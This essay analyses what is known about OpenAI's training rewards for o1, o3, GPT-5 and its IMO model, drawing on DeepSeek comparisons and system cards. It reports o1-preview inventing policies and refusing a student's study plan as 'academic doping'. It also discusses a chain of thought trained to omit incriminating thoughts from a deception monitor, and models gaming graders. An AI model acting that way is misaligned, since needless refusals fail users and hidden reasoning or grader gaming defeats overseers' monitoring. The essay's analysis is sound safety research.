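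He had reasons for this guess. OpenAI had published *Let's Verify Step by Step* the year before, and the few chains of thought in the o1 announcement showed the model turning back from unpromising ideas. o1-preview cost $60 per million output tokens, which would make sense if users were also paying for discarded candidates. OpenAI's chart of accuracy against the amount of compute used at answer time also suggested that the company had a setting to control how widely the model searched.

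Later in 2024, Lambert reversed his position in Interconnects' *OpenAI's o1 using "search" was a PSYOP*, arguing that o1 had learned mostly from tasks with checkable results, such as mathematics problems, code with unit tests and instructions with explicit constraints. He no longer thought the chart required search, since OpenAI could have sampled many answers to each question, sorted them by length and plotted the accuracy of each group. Lambert's group had also seen a model start to write phrases like "wait, let me check that" during a long run of RLVR, which rewarded only outcomes.

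This second account still includes learned graders. Lambert thinks OpenAI had language models find mistakes in failed chains of thought and suggest a better next step, which would have given o1 examples to learn from. He also thinks OpenAI probably had learned verifiers for fields less clear-cut than mathematics and code, but says he doesn't know what they were.

DeepSeek's results, published the following month, are the best support for the view that OpenAI rewarded checkable outcomes. R1-Zero, trained only with rule-based rewards, solved 77.9% of the 2024 AIME problems with one attempt each, compared with 74% for o1. When the most common of several answers was used, R1-Zero scored 86.7% and o1 scored 83%. A developer could therefore reach o1's level in competition mathematics without step rewards or a learned grader, though OpenAI may still have used a more complicated method.

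Two of OpenAI's statements can mislead readers about step rewards. The summary of deliberative alignment mentions "process- and outcome-based supervision". According to the paper's introduction in *LLMs之o3*, the process part is the fine-tuning on reasoning about policies and the outcome part is the reinforcement learning, but the phrase can be mistaken for a reference to a process reward model. OpenAI has also committed not to train policy compliance or user preferences onto the chain of thought. This commitment does not rule out step rewards in mathematics, because a score for whether a line of algebra is correct concerns neither policy nor preference.

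An OpenAI representative told developers that o1 is a "model" and "not a system". This is evidence against a separate scorer working alongside o1 when it answers users, but it doesn't show what OpenAI used in training.

o1's skill in mathematics and code most likely comes mainly from rewards for results that can be checked. This fits the comparison with R1-Zero and OpenAI's emphasis on problems that can be graded objectively. OpenAI may have rewarded individual reasoning steps, but the original evidence for this now has simpler explanations.

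### Rewards in later OpenAI models

In July 2025, an experimental OpenAI model reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by writing proofs in ordinary language. Alex Wei, Sheryl Hsu and Noam Brown, who led the work, discussed it in Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI’s IMO Team on Why Models Are Finally Solving Elite-Level Math*. Wei said that much of the earlier reinforcement learning had focused on verifiable rewards, and that progress on "hard-to-verify tasks" had convinced the team that their new technique was promising.

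They wanted methods that would also work outside mathematics, so they did not use Lean, which could have checked the proofs automatically. Brown said they had already used the techniques in other systems or planned to. He declined to go into much detail about how the techniques worked.

None of the three researchers described a grader, but some kind of learned grader is the obvious candidate for the training reward, since no fixed rule can mark a proof in ordinary prose. DeepSeek published a method of this kind four months later. OpenAI hired former IMO medallists to mark the contest proofs, three for each proof, but their agreement is not evidence of how proofs were scored in training.

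On the hardest problem, the model replied after a great deal of computing that it had no answer instead of inventing a proof, which is a small clue about its reward. A right-or-wrong reward gives 0 for both a false proof and an admission of failure, so it doesn't teach a model to prefer the admission. DeepSeekMath-V2's reward does, because it is higher when the policy assesses its own proof accurately. OpenAI may have used something similar, or the model may have run several attempts in parallel and rejected all of them.

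The timing makes it unlikely that OpenAI used this technique to train o1. Wei said the ideas had started to come together about six months earlier, which would be early 2025. OpenAI had released o1 by then and had described o3's advances in December 2024. Later versions of o3 could have benefited, but nobody in the interview said so. Wei's remark about earlier work gives Lambert's second account some support, though Wei may have been talking about the whole field.

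OpenAI has been more open about safety rewards for its later models. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) describes a reward that penalises unsafe responses in proportion to their severity and rewards helpfulness, including indirect help such as a safer alternative. If a user asks how to open a particular lock, a general explanation of how such locks work could earn more than a flat refusal, while detailed instructions for breaking into a house would earn less.

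The paper compares GPT-5, trained in this way, with o3. GPT-5 was safer on requests with both harmless and harmful uses, its remaining failures were less severe, and it was much more helpful. The paper presents the method as a replacement for training models to either refuse or comply, so o3's safety reward probably distinguished more sharply between refusing and complying than GPT-5's did. The comparison does not show how OpenAI scored o3's mathematics or code.

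### What outsiders cannot check

Outsiders can see a model's errors, but without knowing the rewards, they can't tell whether training reinforced them. For example, OpenAI tested several models on questions designed to reveal social bias. For some, the correct answer was that the text didn't contain enough information to answer.

| Model | Correct when the answer was "unknown" |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 97% |
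| o1-preview | 63% |
| o1 | 96% |
| Deep research | 63% |

An outcome reward could cause this weakness. If every training problem has a definite answer, a guess with a 5% chance of being right has an expected reward of 0.05, while "unknown" gets nothing. A policy trained on such problems may learn to always commit to an answer. The fine-tuning examples could also be the cause. Outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI fixed o1 by changing its reward or its data, or why the problem returned in deep research.

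In another case, described in the o1 system card, OpenAI prompted GPT-4o to look for deception in about 102,000 of o1-preview's responses, and GPT-4o flagged 180. In 91 of these, o1-preview had invented a policy and withheld information because of it. One user wanted a study plan for a university application, and the model refused after reasoning that its help would amount to "academic doping". A grader that saw only final answers might have rewarded unnecessary refusals like this one. Alternatively, training examples full of references to policy might have taught the model to expect a rule for every request.

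It also matters whether any grader read the chain of thought, because the low rate of flagged responses is reassuring only if training didn't teach o1-preview to omit incriminating thoughts. OpenAI's commitment covers policy compliance and user preferences, but a reward for correct steps, short reasoning or consistent language could also change what a model writes. DeepSeek has disclosed which rewards acted on R1's chain of thought, so researchers can account for them when studying its reasoning, which they can't do for o1.

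Knowing the rewards would also help people predict whether models that improve at mathematics will also improve in fields without answer keys. Human trainers who compared two models for OpenAI strongly preferred o1-preview to GPT-4o for data analysis, coding and mathematics, but not for some writing tasks. If o1-preview learned almost entirely from checkable problems, this result fits Yin and colleagues' finding that training on mathematics raised AlpacaEval 2 scores less than half as much as training on chat. In that case, better writing would depend on better learned rewards. If OpenAI had already trained o1-preview heavily on human preferences, the result would be more discouraging, because that training would have failed to give it an advantage on those writing tasks.

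### Reasons for the silence

OpenAI gave three reasons for hiding o1's raw chain of thought: user experience, competitive advantage and keeping the option to monitor it. It has not explained its silence about rewards, but the commercial reason plainly applies. In 2024, even a general description would have helped rivals. Lambert changed his mind about step rewards within a few months, and DeepSeek tried process reward models before giving up on them. If simple answer checks were enough for o1, saying so could have saved competitors a lot of work.

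Information about OpenAI's training methods is worth much less now that DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI have published theirs. The exact problems, tests and grading instructions are still valuable because they take expert work to produce and a competitor could copy them directly.

Security is another reason to withhold details about graders. Someone who knew which harmful responses a safety grader tended to miss would know where to look for weaknesses in the finished model. Published details could also end up in the training data of later models and might help them game the grader, since even the fictional documents that Højmark and colleagues wrote changed o3's behaviour. OpenAI hasn't made this argument publicly, and developers could reduce the second risk by filtering their training data.

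All of these reasons apply much more strongly to a grader's details than to its general type. In the deep research card, OpenAI disclosed in two sentences that the tasks had reference answers or rubrics and that a language model graded the responses. It could say as briefly whether a neural network scored o3's mathematics and code, and whether that network read the chain of thought, without revealing any problems or grading instructions.
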